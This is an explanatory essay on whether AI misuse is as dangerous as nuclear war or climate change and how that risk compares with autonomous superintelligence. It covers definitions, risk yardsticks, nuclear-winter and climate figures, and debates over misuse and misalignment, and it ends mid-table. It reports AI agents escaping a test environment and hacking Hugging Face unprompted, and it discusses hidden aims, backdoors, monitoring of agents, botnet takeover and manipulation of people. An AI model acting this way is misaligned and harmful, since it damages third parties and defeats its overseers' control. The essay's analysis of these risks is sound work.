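# Is misuse of AI tools as dangerous as climate change or nuclear war, and how does it compare with autonomous superintelligence?

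## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable systems. Many people who work there say publicly that AI could cause a global disaster, though they do not all have the same disaster in mind.

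One claim is that people will use AI as a tool against one another, as they have used chemistry, aircraft and nuclear physics. On this view, the tool is so powerful that the harm could be as bad as that of climate change or nuclear war. The other claim is that an AI far more able than people, pursuing its own aims without human direction, would be a greater danger than any human with a tool, or a different kind of danger, because people might have no way to stop it.

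Many people worry about both misuse and loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that the world would soon face models "that can be used against us or that could evade human control", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), likewise lists losing control of AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism as separate risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Both dangers could involve the same weapon. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, fears that a superhuman AI could design "very nasty viruses", while the usual fear about misuse is that a terrorist will get an AI to help design one. The virus and the number of deaths might be the same in either case, but the cases differ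 in who chose to release the virus and whether anyone could stop what followed.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The best-known comparison of AI with other catastrophes is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics, nuclear technology and climate change.

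Climate change itself is missing from the sentence. The words "such as" leave the list open, so the omission is no verdict on how bad climate change is, but anyone who cites the Statement for a comparison with climate change has added that part. The sentence is also about priority and not about size. (The headline of the press release goes further, and puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".)

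The sentence also does not specify whether the extinction would be caused by people misusing AI or by AI itself. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, mentioned both possibilities in the press release, listing "malicious use" among the immediate risks and separately describing future AIs that could threaten human existence. The Statement's wording is looser than his, and probably had to be. David Krueger, the AI researcher who proposed it, wanted a single sentence rather than a long letter so that more people could agree to it. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), gives the aim as opening up discussion of risks that people find hard to raise. Somebody afraid of terrorists and somebody afraid of the machines could sign the same text. The Statement is therefore good evidence that serious people worry about AI and extinction, but it does not show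 which of the two claims they believe.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

The disagreement became public three years later. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. On 8 September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

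Coxon is a weaker witness to misconduct than the headlines suggested. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors; he feared the effect competitive pressure would have later. But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people want, backed him within hours and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above one in ten. Hubinger also wrote that he thinks the risk from present models is low, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Days later Amodei called on the industry to slow down. These warnings were mostly about the second claim, and they came from people with inside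 knowledge who also had careers and money at stake in the answer.

Some of the replies dismissed the whole subject. President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax" and said it came from the same people who warn about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the extinction story comes from the AI industry itself and that journalists have repeated it without asking where it came from. A common version of this charge is that the warnings are advertising. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* makes a decent counterargument that talk of pauses threatens the companies' revenue and their plans to sell shares, though it also calls the extinction percentages guesswork.

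Other critics accept that there is a danger but attribute it to people. Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects any AI strong enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value humanity. If he is wrong, he expects people to have comparably strong AIs on their side. He does fear people who train AI for destruction and use it against other people. Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, calls technology morally neutral and says the outcome depends on those who invent, introduce and regulate it. A columnist in the L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that everything people attribute to an AI system comes down at some level to human activity. The columnist includes the July break-in, saying that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that would have prevented it.

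The columnist's point about the safeguards is fair, but it is about blame. The agents still attacked targets that, by Amodei's account, nobody had asked them to attack. An engineer can be wholly at fault for a machine whose behavior nobody wanted, and people who fear autonomous AI mostly agree that careless developers would be the cause of it. In *How AI Could Kill Us All*, Michael Klare (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same incident. He writes that a superintelligent AI would not be a tool for human objectives and would owe no loyalty to its makers. No such system exists, and one break-in by much weaker systems is limited evidence for his forecast.

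By the end of November the argument had moved on to what to do. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed a training run and Amodei had asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the two dangers separate causes. Whether somebody can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. A day later, Lifland (2026) replied on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement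 with China.

### Definitions

Much of the quarrel comes from people using the same words for different things. The table fixes one meaning for each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harm that a person or group deliberately brings about with an AI system that does what they ask | A terrorist group asks for help in making a virus deadlier, gets it, and releases the virus |
| Malfunction | Harm that nobody intended, from an AI system that fails or that people rely on beyond its competence, without the system pursuing an aim against its users | An army trusts an AI system's choice of target and bombs a school |
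| Misalignment | An AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not want it to have | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face during a test |
| Loss of control | A state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their wishes | AI agents copy themselves across the internet faster than anyone can remove them |
| Tool AI | An AI system that answers or assists while a person chooses the goal and takes the actions | A doctor asks a chatbot what a rash might be, then decides on the treatment |
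| AI agent | An AI system that receives a goal and itself chooses and carries out the steps towards it | A programmer tells a system to fix a bug; it finds the fault, rewrites the code and runs the tests |
| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work | None exists; a system that outdid the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own jobs would be on the way |
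| Global catastrophe | An event that seriously harms people worldwide; forecasters often set the bar at the death of a tenth of humanity within five years | A pandemic kills 900 million people in two years |
| Existential catastrophe | Human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could become | An AI with orders to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories |

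Misuse requires an AI system that obeys, whereas misalignment requires one that in some respect does not, so progress against one danger need not help with the other. A perfectly obedient system with no safeguards, for example, would help a murderer. Misuse also depends on the user's purpose, which the developer often cannot see. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* describes how Anthropic blocked a request for help with research on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful, though the company itself noted that such research could lead to better vaccines.

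The claim that "humans are the danger" covers both misuse and malfunction, which call for different remedies. The L.A. Times columnist presents the school in the table as a real case. He writes that at the outset of the Iran war, the United States bombed a primary school and killed as many as 180 people, most of them girls, after the military relied on AI to identify the target. He offers this as proof that human handlers need watching. But by his own account, the handlers erred because they trusted the system, so keeping AI away from bad actors would not have prevented the bombing.

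Loss of control is a condition of the world, and misalignment, a property of a system, is one possible cause of it. People remain in control of a misaligned model if its developer can switch it off. The July break-in seems to have been such a case, although OpenAI did not notice it until Hugging Face got in touch, according to Jesse Singal in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. The company could then pause some of its tests and add monitoring. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a similar swarm, more capable but with no better aims, could take over the entire internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). If nobody could clear the botnet, that would be loss of control, and it could happen well short of superintelligence.

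"Superintelligence" is the least precise of these terms. Singal remarks that it has no precise definition, and press usage varies. CBS News uses it for an AI agent smarter than the sharpest human minds, while Klare includes models that merely replicate human intelligence. The argument that superintelligence is a different kind of danger rests on people being unable to outthink the system or catch its mistakes in time. A machine only as clever as a clever person would not obviously put them in that position, though a million copies of it might. The argument therefore needs the strict meaning given in the table.

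The last two terms differ in whether humanity can recover, though they are easy to confuse. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, more than any war has killed, but over seven billion would survive and could rebuild. Humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, even one that killed nobody. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the paper clip example, wrote that a superintelligence might bring about a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable but has permanently lost the things that make human life go well.

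### AI systems in December 2026

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but AI agents are in everyday use. In 2023, Amodei writes, models could not act coherently in the world; now a large and growing share of programmers supervise agents that write code for them, and the agents create subagents to share the work. Hundreds of agents coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face. AI companies also report original results in science. OpenAI says it has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the L.A. Times columnist, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with OpenAI's tools has questioned that claim and in effect accused the company of plagiarism, which it denies. AI also does a growing part of the work of building the next generation of AI, which Amodei says is the main reason progress has sped up so sharply since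 the summer.

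## What it means for a risk to be comparable to nuclear war or climate change

Whether systems like these are "as dangerous as" nuclear war depends on what they can do and how we measure danger. People who compare dangers use at least five measures, and often switch between them without noticing. They consider the number of deaths if the event happens, the probability that it happens in a given year, the expected deaths (the product of the first two), the chance that the event ends in human extinction, and whether any survivors could recover.

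### Three imaginary hazards

Hazard A kills 100,000 people every year for certain, as a common disease might. Hazard B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people. Hazard C has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people.

| Yardstick | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 100,000 | 100 million | 8 billion |
| Yearly probability | Certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
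| Expected deaths per year | 100,000 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Yearly chance of extinction | None | None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Could humanity recover? | Yes | Yes | No |

They rank C, B, A by severity and A, B, C by probability, so anyone who argues from only one of these measures can get either ranking by choosing which one to use.

A and B have the same expected deaths, but their likely outcomes are very different. Over 75 years, A kills 7.5 million people, and everybody knows it. B has about a 93% chance of never happening in that time and about a 7% chance of killing at least 100 million people, more than the Second World War did. A government that waits for evidence will deal with A and neglect B, and this will seem sensible in most possible futures because B never happens in them.

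C causes the fewest expected deaths, though only a fifth fewer than A or B, and the chance of it happening within 75 years is about 1 in 1,300. It ranks last if only people now alive count, but it can rank first if the people who would otherwise have been born count too. Suppose humanity would go on for another 10,000 years with 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than now. Extinction would then prevent a trillion lives, and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of that comes to 10 million expected lives lost a year, a hundred times the toll of A or B. Even two billion future lives would be enough to make C equal to the other two.

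Some philosophers object that nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the missing trillion people are not a loss. On that view C stays at 80,000, though these philosophers may regret the end of music and science for other reasons. A factual complication gets less attention, which is that the victims of A and B would have had descendants too. C is far worse only because the survivors of B can make up their numbers over a few generations, while after C nobody is left to do so. The argument from future generations therefore depends on whether humanity can recover. A disaster that left a few million people permanently unable to rebuild would rank close to C, even though most measures of extinction would not count it.

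Official definitions allow for all of this. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke (2024), *Global Existential Risks*, defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction and does not mention permanent losses short of extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide, with no minimum number of deaths. B might well qualify as a global catastrophic risk under the law, but it would have to be eight times as deadly to meet the forecasters' usual threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity.

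### Nuclear war

A nuclear war would kill people first by blast, burns and radiation. The next danger would be soot from burning cities. If the fires are intense enough, the soot rises above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out, and sunlight heats it so that it rises further. It can stay there for years, spread around the planet and dim the sunlight, so that crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists in the 1980s named this nuclear winter.

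The most familiar famine estimates come from simulations published in 2022. Researchers ran a climate model for several hypothetical nuclear wars, then fed the predicted temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into crop and fishery models.

| Imaginary war | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100, each about the size of the Hiroshima bomb | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
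| India and Pakistan, larger | 500, each nearly seven times that size | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, with strikes on China too | 4,400 of the larger size | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Famine accounts for most of the toll in every row. Even the smallest war cuts the calories in the world's main crops by about 7%, which would be a bigger shock than any since records began in 1961. The largest cuts them by about 90% in the third and fourth years, and cools the air over farmland by up to 14.8°C. (During the last ice age the world as a whole was about 5°C colder than now.)

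These numbers depend on assumptions about people as much as about soot. The modelers assumed that international food trade stops, that stores run out within the first year, that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. Different assumptions would change the toll a great deal. The table shows 2.5 billion people without food after the larger India–Pakistan war, but the world would still grow enough for everybody if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared equally across borders. Hardly anyone expects that, but it means that whether there is a terrible famine depends partly on politics. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* likewise says that the long-run toll depends on how food production adapts, and points to research by the group ALLFED on foods that could replace failed harvests.

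Scientists dispute whether enough soot gets that high. According to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at Livermore and Los Alamos, which design American nuclear weapons, generally do not. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, since a first strike makes little sense if its smoke would starve the attacker. He grants that the university scientists were not politically neutral either. These interests are a good reason to check both groups' work, but they don't show that either group is wrong.

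The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a neutral review requested by Congress, does not take sides. It includes no new modeling and does not tie particular wars to particular outcomes. The largest gaps it found were in how much there is to burn in a modern city, how much of that turns into soot, and how people and economies would react. The committee also judged that a country would more likely use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and the review's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in the table. Five billion deaths therefore looks more like a bad case than a central estimate. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same question in 2027.

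In the abstract of his October lecture at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Brian Toon notes that estimates of deaths range from none to everyone on Earth. Toon, who has modeled nuclear winter for decades, puts deaths from the explosions in the hundreds of millions. He says environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, though these deaths are much harder to predict.

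Newer work mostly extends the smaller scenario. A University of Exeter team modeled a war on the border of Ukraine and Russia that puts five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the model, the northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C on average in the first year and parts of Russia by as much as 5°C, with disturbances lasting about six years (Piacente, 2026, *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*). The team assumed this amount of soot, so the result doesn't show whether a small war would produce that much. Soot would also cause slower harm by damaging the ozone layer. The simulations in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) show thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia after a war between India and Pakistan. Those deaths would continue for a century because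 exposure raises a person's risk for life.

The probability is even less certain than the toll. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND for the US government, found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century from negligible to more than 80%. The historical record shows that the chance is real but not how large it is. A commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The close calls happened about once every three years, and none led to nuclear war.

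An illustrative 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a full US–Russian war would mean 360,000 expected deaths a year from the explosions alone, and more than five million if the famine models are right. Nuclear war therefore resembles hazard B, but its severity is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and its probability is much more uncertain than that.

### Climate change

Climate change is closer to hazard A, except that it gets worse. *Eșecul politicilor climatice afectează direct sănătatea umană* (2025), an article on the Romanian news site Ziare.com, reports findings from the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health. Exposure to heat killed more than 500,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, and wildfire smoke killed a record 154,000 in 2024. Neither figure measures the effect of warming alone, since heat waves and wildfires killed people before the climate changed. But the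 review found that heat deaths had risen steeply since the 1990s. It also attributed more than 2.5 million deaths in 2022 to air pollution from fossil fuels. Those deaths share a cause with global warming, but they would occur even without it.

To project future harm, the Lancet commission counted years of healthy life instead of deaths. It calculated that limiting warming to about 1.8°C, rather than letting it reach 4.4°C, could save 1.89 billion healthy years, according to UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100*. If all of those years were lost to early deaths, at 30 years per death, that would be about 63 million deaths, or more than 800,000 a year over 75 years. This conversion is crude because illness makes up part of the total, which would lower the number of deaths, while heat kills many old people with fewer than 30 years left, which would raise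 it. The order of magnitude is still tens of millions of deaths over most of a century.

The 4.4°C case is also unlikely. Willis and colleagues put the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1%. They consider 2°C likely, and call it catastrophic for some places and regions but not for the world as a whole. So the figure of 1.89 billion years is the gap between a good outcome and a very bad one, and most plausible futures lie in between. Scientists are less sure about tipping points (thresholds past which an ice sheet or a forest keeps shrinking by itself), which could make the later decades worse than projected.

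Few researchers expect warming to cause extinction directly. The Lancet commission sorted hundreds of threats into a pyramid with human extinction at the top, and Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* reports that climate change sits one level below, alongside air pollution, smoking and obesity. One reason is that warming is gradual enough for people to move, build and plant differently. The National Academies committee thinks a sudden nuclear cooling would barely allow such adaptation. Another reason is that some regions would remain livable even in a much hotter world. Warming could still contribute to a larger disaster indirectly, for instance by causing food shortages that push nuclear powers towards war.

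There is less agreement about nuclear war. The commission put it in the top level, and Willis and colleagues write that the ecological damage could end in extinction. But people survive even in the famine simulations of the largest war, where Australia still has enough wheat to feed its people and New Zealand suffers less than most. A later RAND study reached a similar view. Its lead scientist, Michael Vermeer, argued that people live too far apart for the existing warheads to kill them all, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

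"As bad as climate change" and "as bad as nuclear war" are therefore separate claims that need separate evidence. To match climate change, AI would have to cause roughly half a million deaths every year, which officials could in principle count. It causes nothing close to that now. To match nuclear war, there would have to be a believable way for AI to cause tens of millions of deaths or more within a few years, though it might kill no one before then. The fact that AI has not killed many people so far is therefore a good reply to the climate comparison but not to the nuclear one.

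### AI beside the other two

The law that Pielke quotes also ordered the government to compare the largest risks. The resulting report, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and estimates how likely and how harmful each would be "where feasible". Willis and colleagues give a return period of about 15,000 years for a giant volcanic eruption but no number for AI. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and say that it depends on human decisions about safety and use. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling of AI risk.

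The researchers did describe how AI could do harm. It could amplify other catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, and might end with people losing power over their own affairs. In a chart of the quality of the evidence and the reach of the consequences, the researchers placed AI's effects on existing risks separately from "unaligned artificial general intelligence". (Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do most kinds of mental work.) This split roughly matches the two claims in the public dispute.

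Willis and colleagues also listed measures for response and recovery. After a nuclear war, governments could draw on stockpiles of food and medicine, and after a pandemic begins, they can speed up vaccines. For an AI catastrophe, Willis and colleagues wrote that the category did not apply, because nobody knows enough about how one would unfold.

The assessment therefore supports listing AI alongside nuclear war and climate change, but not ranking it above or below them. It dates from 2024, before AI agents attacked other companies' computers without being asked. Those incidents are better evidence about how AI systems behave than anything the RAND researchers had, but they don't provide a yearly probability of mass death.

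The Lancet commission, which reported in October 2026, attempted a common measure. Its 35 members estimated how many years of healthy life people could lose to each threat by 2100. The commission listed only threats that could take more than a billion life years over 75 years, its co-chair Christopher Murray explained in CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*. It estimated a loss of about 10.4 billion years from the malicious use of AI, close to the figures for natural pandemics and obesity, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. That is more than five times the number of years saved by limiting warming, although the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing.

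AI and obesity match in the same way as hazards A and C. People are losing healthy years to obesity now, and researchers can estimate the loss from data. The AI figure is theoretical because no malicious use on a global scale has happened, and the forecasters the commission consulted disagreed widely. The same total can also describe very different risks. As a rough calculation, eight billion people with perhaps 40 healthy years ahead of them have 320 billion years to lose. A loss of 10.4 billion could then mean a 3% chance that everyone dies or the certain death of 260 million people, and a government would prepare for these in very different ways.

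The commission's list of ways in which malicious AI could do harm includes the design of biological weapons, ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks and, as Common Dreams quotes it, "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". Because this last item is misalignment rather than malicious use, readers cannot use the 10.4 billion to compare human misuse with autonomous AI. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), the only AI risk among the five big risks is AI in military decision-making. "AI" on a list of catastrophes can therefore mean a weapon, an adviser to generals or an independent actor, and the numbers in a comparison mean little unless it specifies which.

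### Sudden attack or slow breakdown

Some critics think nuclear war is the wrong model altogether. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists written about a year after the Statement on AI Risk, argues that comparing AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack repeats the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War. It proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison, because the disruption would spread through global systems in ways that are hard to foresee. Its examples for AI are disinformation that breeds distrust, social media algorithms that polarize people, and synthetic media that weaken democracy.

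The essay is right that most of the damage from a catastrophe can come from the failures it sets off. In the famine simulations, far more people go hungry than die in the explosions, and many of the hungry live in countries that were not bombed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* extends the point to water, power, trade and finance systems, which businesses and governments have built for efficiency, with little slack. Even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far away, when governments were least able to cope. If AI amplifies existing risks, as the RAND researchers expect, its harm might well spread the same way.

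Nuclear winter is an odd comparison for a slow danger, however, because it has a definite trigger and would start fast. The National Academies committee expects sunlight to fall at once and rainfall to change within two weeks. Distrust and polarization build up over years without any single cause, which makes them more like climate change. They are also less severe than nuclear winter. To kill as many people, disinformation would have to break something that keeps people alive, such as the grain trade or public trust in vaccines, in many countries at the same time. That is conceivable, but anyone who believes it should explain how it would happen.

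The analogy also fits only some of the risks, namely malfunction and some kinds of misuse, where people and institutions gradually come to depend on systems that mislead them. A terrorist who released a virus with an AI system's help would cause sudden harm. An AI system that took over computer networks might too, or it might gain influence so gradually that nobody noticed a turning point. Speed affects several of the five yardsticks, though it is not one of them. Slow harm gives people time to react, which lowers the toll and makes recovery more likely, if they recognize the harm in time to act.

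### Extinction as the standard

In November 2026, two writers in the Breakthrough Journal made a different complaint, that concern about AI has fixed on extinction at the expense of likelier disasters. Both have long argued against predictions of technological doom in debates over environmental policy. Their best example is the later RAND study, in which researchers looked for ways that AI could kill everyone. The researchers ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of people. The two writers reply that an AI-enabled nuclear holocaust would be unthinkable whether or not anybody survived it.

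This is correct as a criticism of using extinction as the minimum standard. Nuclear war would probably not meet that standard, and climate change almost certainly would not. A safety policy that covered only threats to the whole species would leave out both of the benchmarks people use to explain how serious AI is. It would also leave out Hazard B and most of what people fear from terrorists with AI tools.

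But the writers also want less attention paid to extinction for a separate reason, which is that they find the routes to it far-fetched. They say there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and that the alarming incidents all involved models under test. If they are right, that is a reason to give C a low probability. It doesn't show that a disaster that kills half of humanity would be as bad as extinction. C already has a low probability in the example, and someone who values future generations can accept a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year and still put C first.

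The annual probability at which C matches A and B depends on whose lives count. It is 1 in 80,000 if only people now alive count, and about 1 in 10 million if the trillion future lives count as well. The best-known estimates for AI are above both thresholds. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, gives an estimate far above them, but it covers existential catastrophe, which includes permanent losses short of extinction. The middle estimate from forecasters with strong track records in a large tournament is for extinction itself, and is only a few times higher than the 1 in 80,000 threshold. Anyone who wants to take extinction off the agenda therefore has to show that such estimates are too high. Leaving out future people makes that easier, because the estimates would have to be wrong by less, but it isn't enough by itself.

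## Whether the line between tool and agent holds

Dividing the probability of an AI catastrophe between human misuse and autonomous AI requires a way to tell the two apart. The usual test is whether somebody used the system as a tool or the system acted on its own as an agent. This test works for a hammer and would probably work for a superintelligence, but it works less well for current AI systems.

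### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that people who worried about superintelligence were overlooking a safer way to build it. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it for the driver to follow, change or ignore. He thought a vastly more intelligent system could similarly calculate which action best served some aim, show its user the plan and the likely consequences, and leave the decision to them.

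The reply that has held up best is that people seldom want only a plan. Someone who asks for the fastest route to Albany would often rather have the car drive them there. But a superintelligent car told to get there as fast as possible might send other drivers emotionally manipulative emails to keep them off the road. A superintelligent route planner might also misbehave, for example by diverting self-driving cars to collect traffic data. Its engineers could forbid it to change anything outside its own working memory, but a car under the same rule couldn't drive.

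Ordinary office automation tends to develop the same way. A systems administrator writes a program to answer a question, checks its answers for a while, and then lets it act on them because approving every step is tedious.

Pure advice has a weakness too. People would most want a very capable system's advice on problems they could not have worked out themselves, but if they follow a long plan without understanding it, they are only formally making the decision. Karnofsky's safeguard therefore works less well for plans people don't understand, which are the ones that most need it.

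The proposal failed as a guide to what companies would build, since they now sell agents to anyone who wants one, but a weaker form of it survives as a safety measure. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes a setting for its programming agent in which a second model checks any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts the company tested. The same model can therefore be nearly a tool or fully an agent, depending on its permissions and how often someone checks what it is doing.

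Even a sharp line between tools and agents would not separate misuse from misalignment. A criminal can misuse an agent, and a system that only answers questions could still slant its answers to serve an aim that nobody gave it.

### Objections to the split between misuse and misalignment

Some people would drop that second distinction as well. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Richard Ngo draws on his research at OpenAI to argue that it helps neither engineers nor governments. As AI systems become agents, he says, misusing one will mean telling it to do something harmful by itself, and what follows will look much the same as if the system had acted unprompted.

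Ngo argues on technical grounds that the defenses overlap. A company needs much the same equipment to monitor its models for bad behavior as it does to monitor its users. A model that hides its aims until the right moment poses nearly the same problem as one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in it, because in both cases some unknown input will radically change what the model does. And a message from one AI that leads another to misbehave resembles a jailbreak, a prompt that a person uses to make a model break its rules.

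Ngo's argument about government is that "misuse" groups together threats that require opposite policies. Someone who fears that terrorists will build biological weapons will want to stop powerful models from being freely downloadable. Someone who fears the same weapons from states may want more open models, because the states will have the technology anyway and everybody else needs it for defense. Misalignment varies as much, since a misaligned model on one rented server is a different problem from the same model used throughout a major military. Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge of it.

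He is right about monitoring, and right that the identity of the misuser matters a great deal. But who gave the order often determines what will stop the attack. Police can end a terrorist plot by arresting the terrorists if they are directing the AI, but arresting the people in a coalition that the AI directs may achieve little. Similarly, a developer whose model obeyed a murderer has to teach it to refuse such requests or restrict who can use it, while one whose model attacked somebody unprompted has to find out what in its training led to that. The idea of a coalition also leaves out attackers who aren't seeking power in any ordinary sense, such as a cult that wants everybody dead or, as far as anyone has found, the agents in the incidents of July 2026.

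Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) describes a harder case. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His company will thrive if he buys it, and he will struggle otherwise. He suspects that if everybody buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems gradually accumulate resources and eventually use the whole universe to keep many 21st-century businesses nominally successful, which is worthless to everyone.

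Grace asks whether this outcome was misuse, misalignment or an accident. It sounds like misuse because Bob chose it knowingly, and like misalignment because the values that won were the AI's. It could also have been an accident, if the legislators who left such a choice to Bob simply made a mistake. She answers that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together, at everyone else's expense, and that this is a natural way for an economy to ruin the future.

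Grace defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, but Bob only wants a good business and puts up with the harm. Criminal law often draws the same line between a person who means to cause harm and one who merely foresees it. On that reading, her case shows that a category is missing more than it blurs the existing ones. The missing category is harm that people foresee and accept because others will bear it. Climate change is the best-known example, and Grace herself compares Bob to businesses that run gas vehicles. If AI ever does damage in the way climate change does, many people like Bob may be a more likely cause than terrorists or a machine revolt.

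The rest of her argument stands. Bob's indifference and the AI's strange aim were both necessary for the disaster, so removing either would have prevented it. Asking whether misuse or misalignment caused a disaster can be a bad question, like asking whether the match or the petrol caused a fire. Anyone who adds up deaths under the two headings will have to decide how to count cases that belong under both.

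The two writers in the Breakthrough Journal go further and call the concept of misalignment incoherent. People call a model misaligned both when it follows instructions, for example to make a bioweapon, and when it does not, for example by hacking a website to get an answer it was supposed to work out.

The contradiction mostly disappears once one specifies whose instructions the model is meant to follow. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". A model that helps with a bioweapon obeys its user but breaks its developer's limits, while a model that hacks a website breaks everyone's. The writers are still right that many people loosely use one word for both. Under the narrower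 definition, which requires an aim that neither the developer nor the user wanted the system to have, the bioweapon is a case of misuse and only the hacking is misalignment.

Another objection is that there is no single human will for an AI to be aligned with. Nearly everyone would agree that AI should not kill people, for instance, yet armies are building autonomous weapons to do that. This is a serious problem for aligning AI with humanity as a whole, but it matters less when judging only whether a particular system did something that nobody in charge of it wanted.

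### Four hard cases

The definitions give fairly clear answers to the cases that people most often raise against them, though two of the answers are mixed.

| Case | Who chose the goal | Did the system do as told? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obedient model helps a terrorist plan an attack | The terrorist | Yes | Misuse |
| A model persuades a person to do something harmful for it | The system | No | Misalignment |
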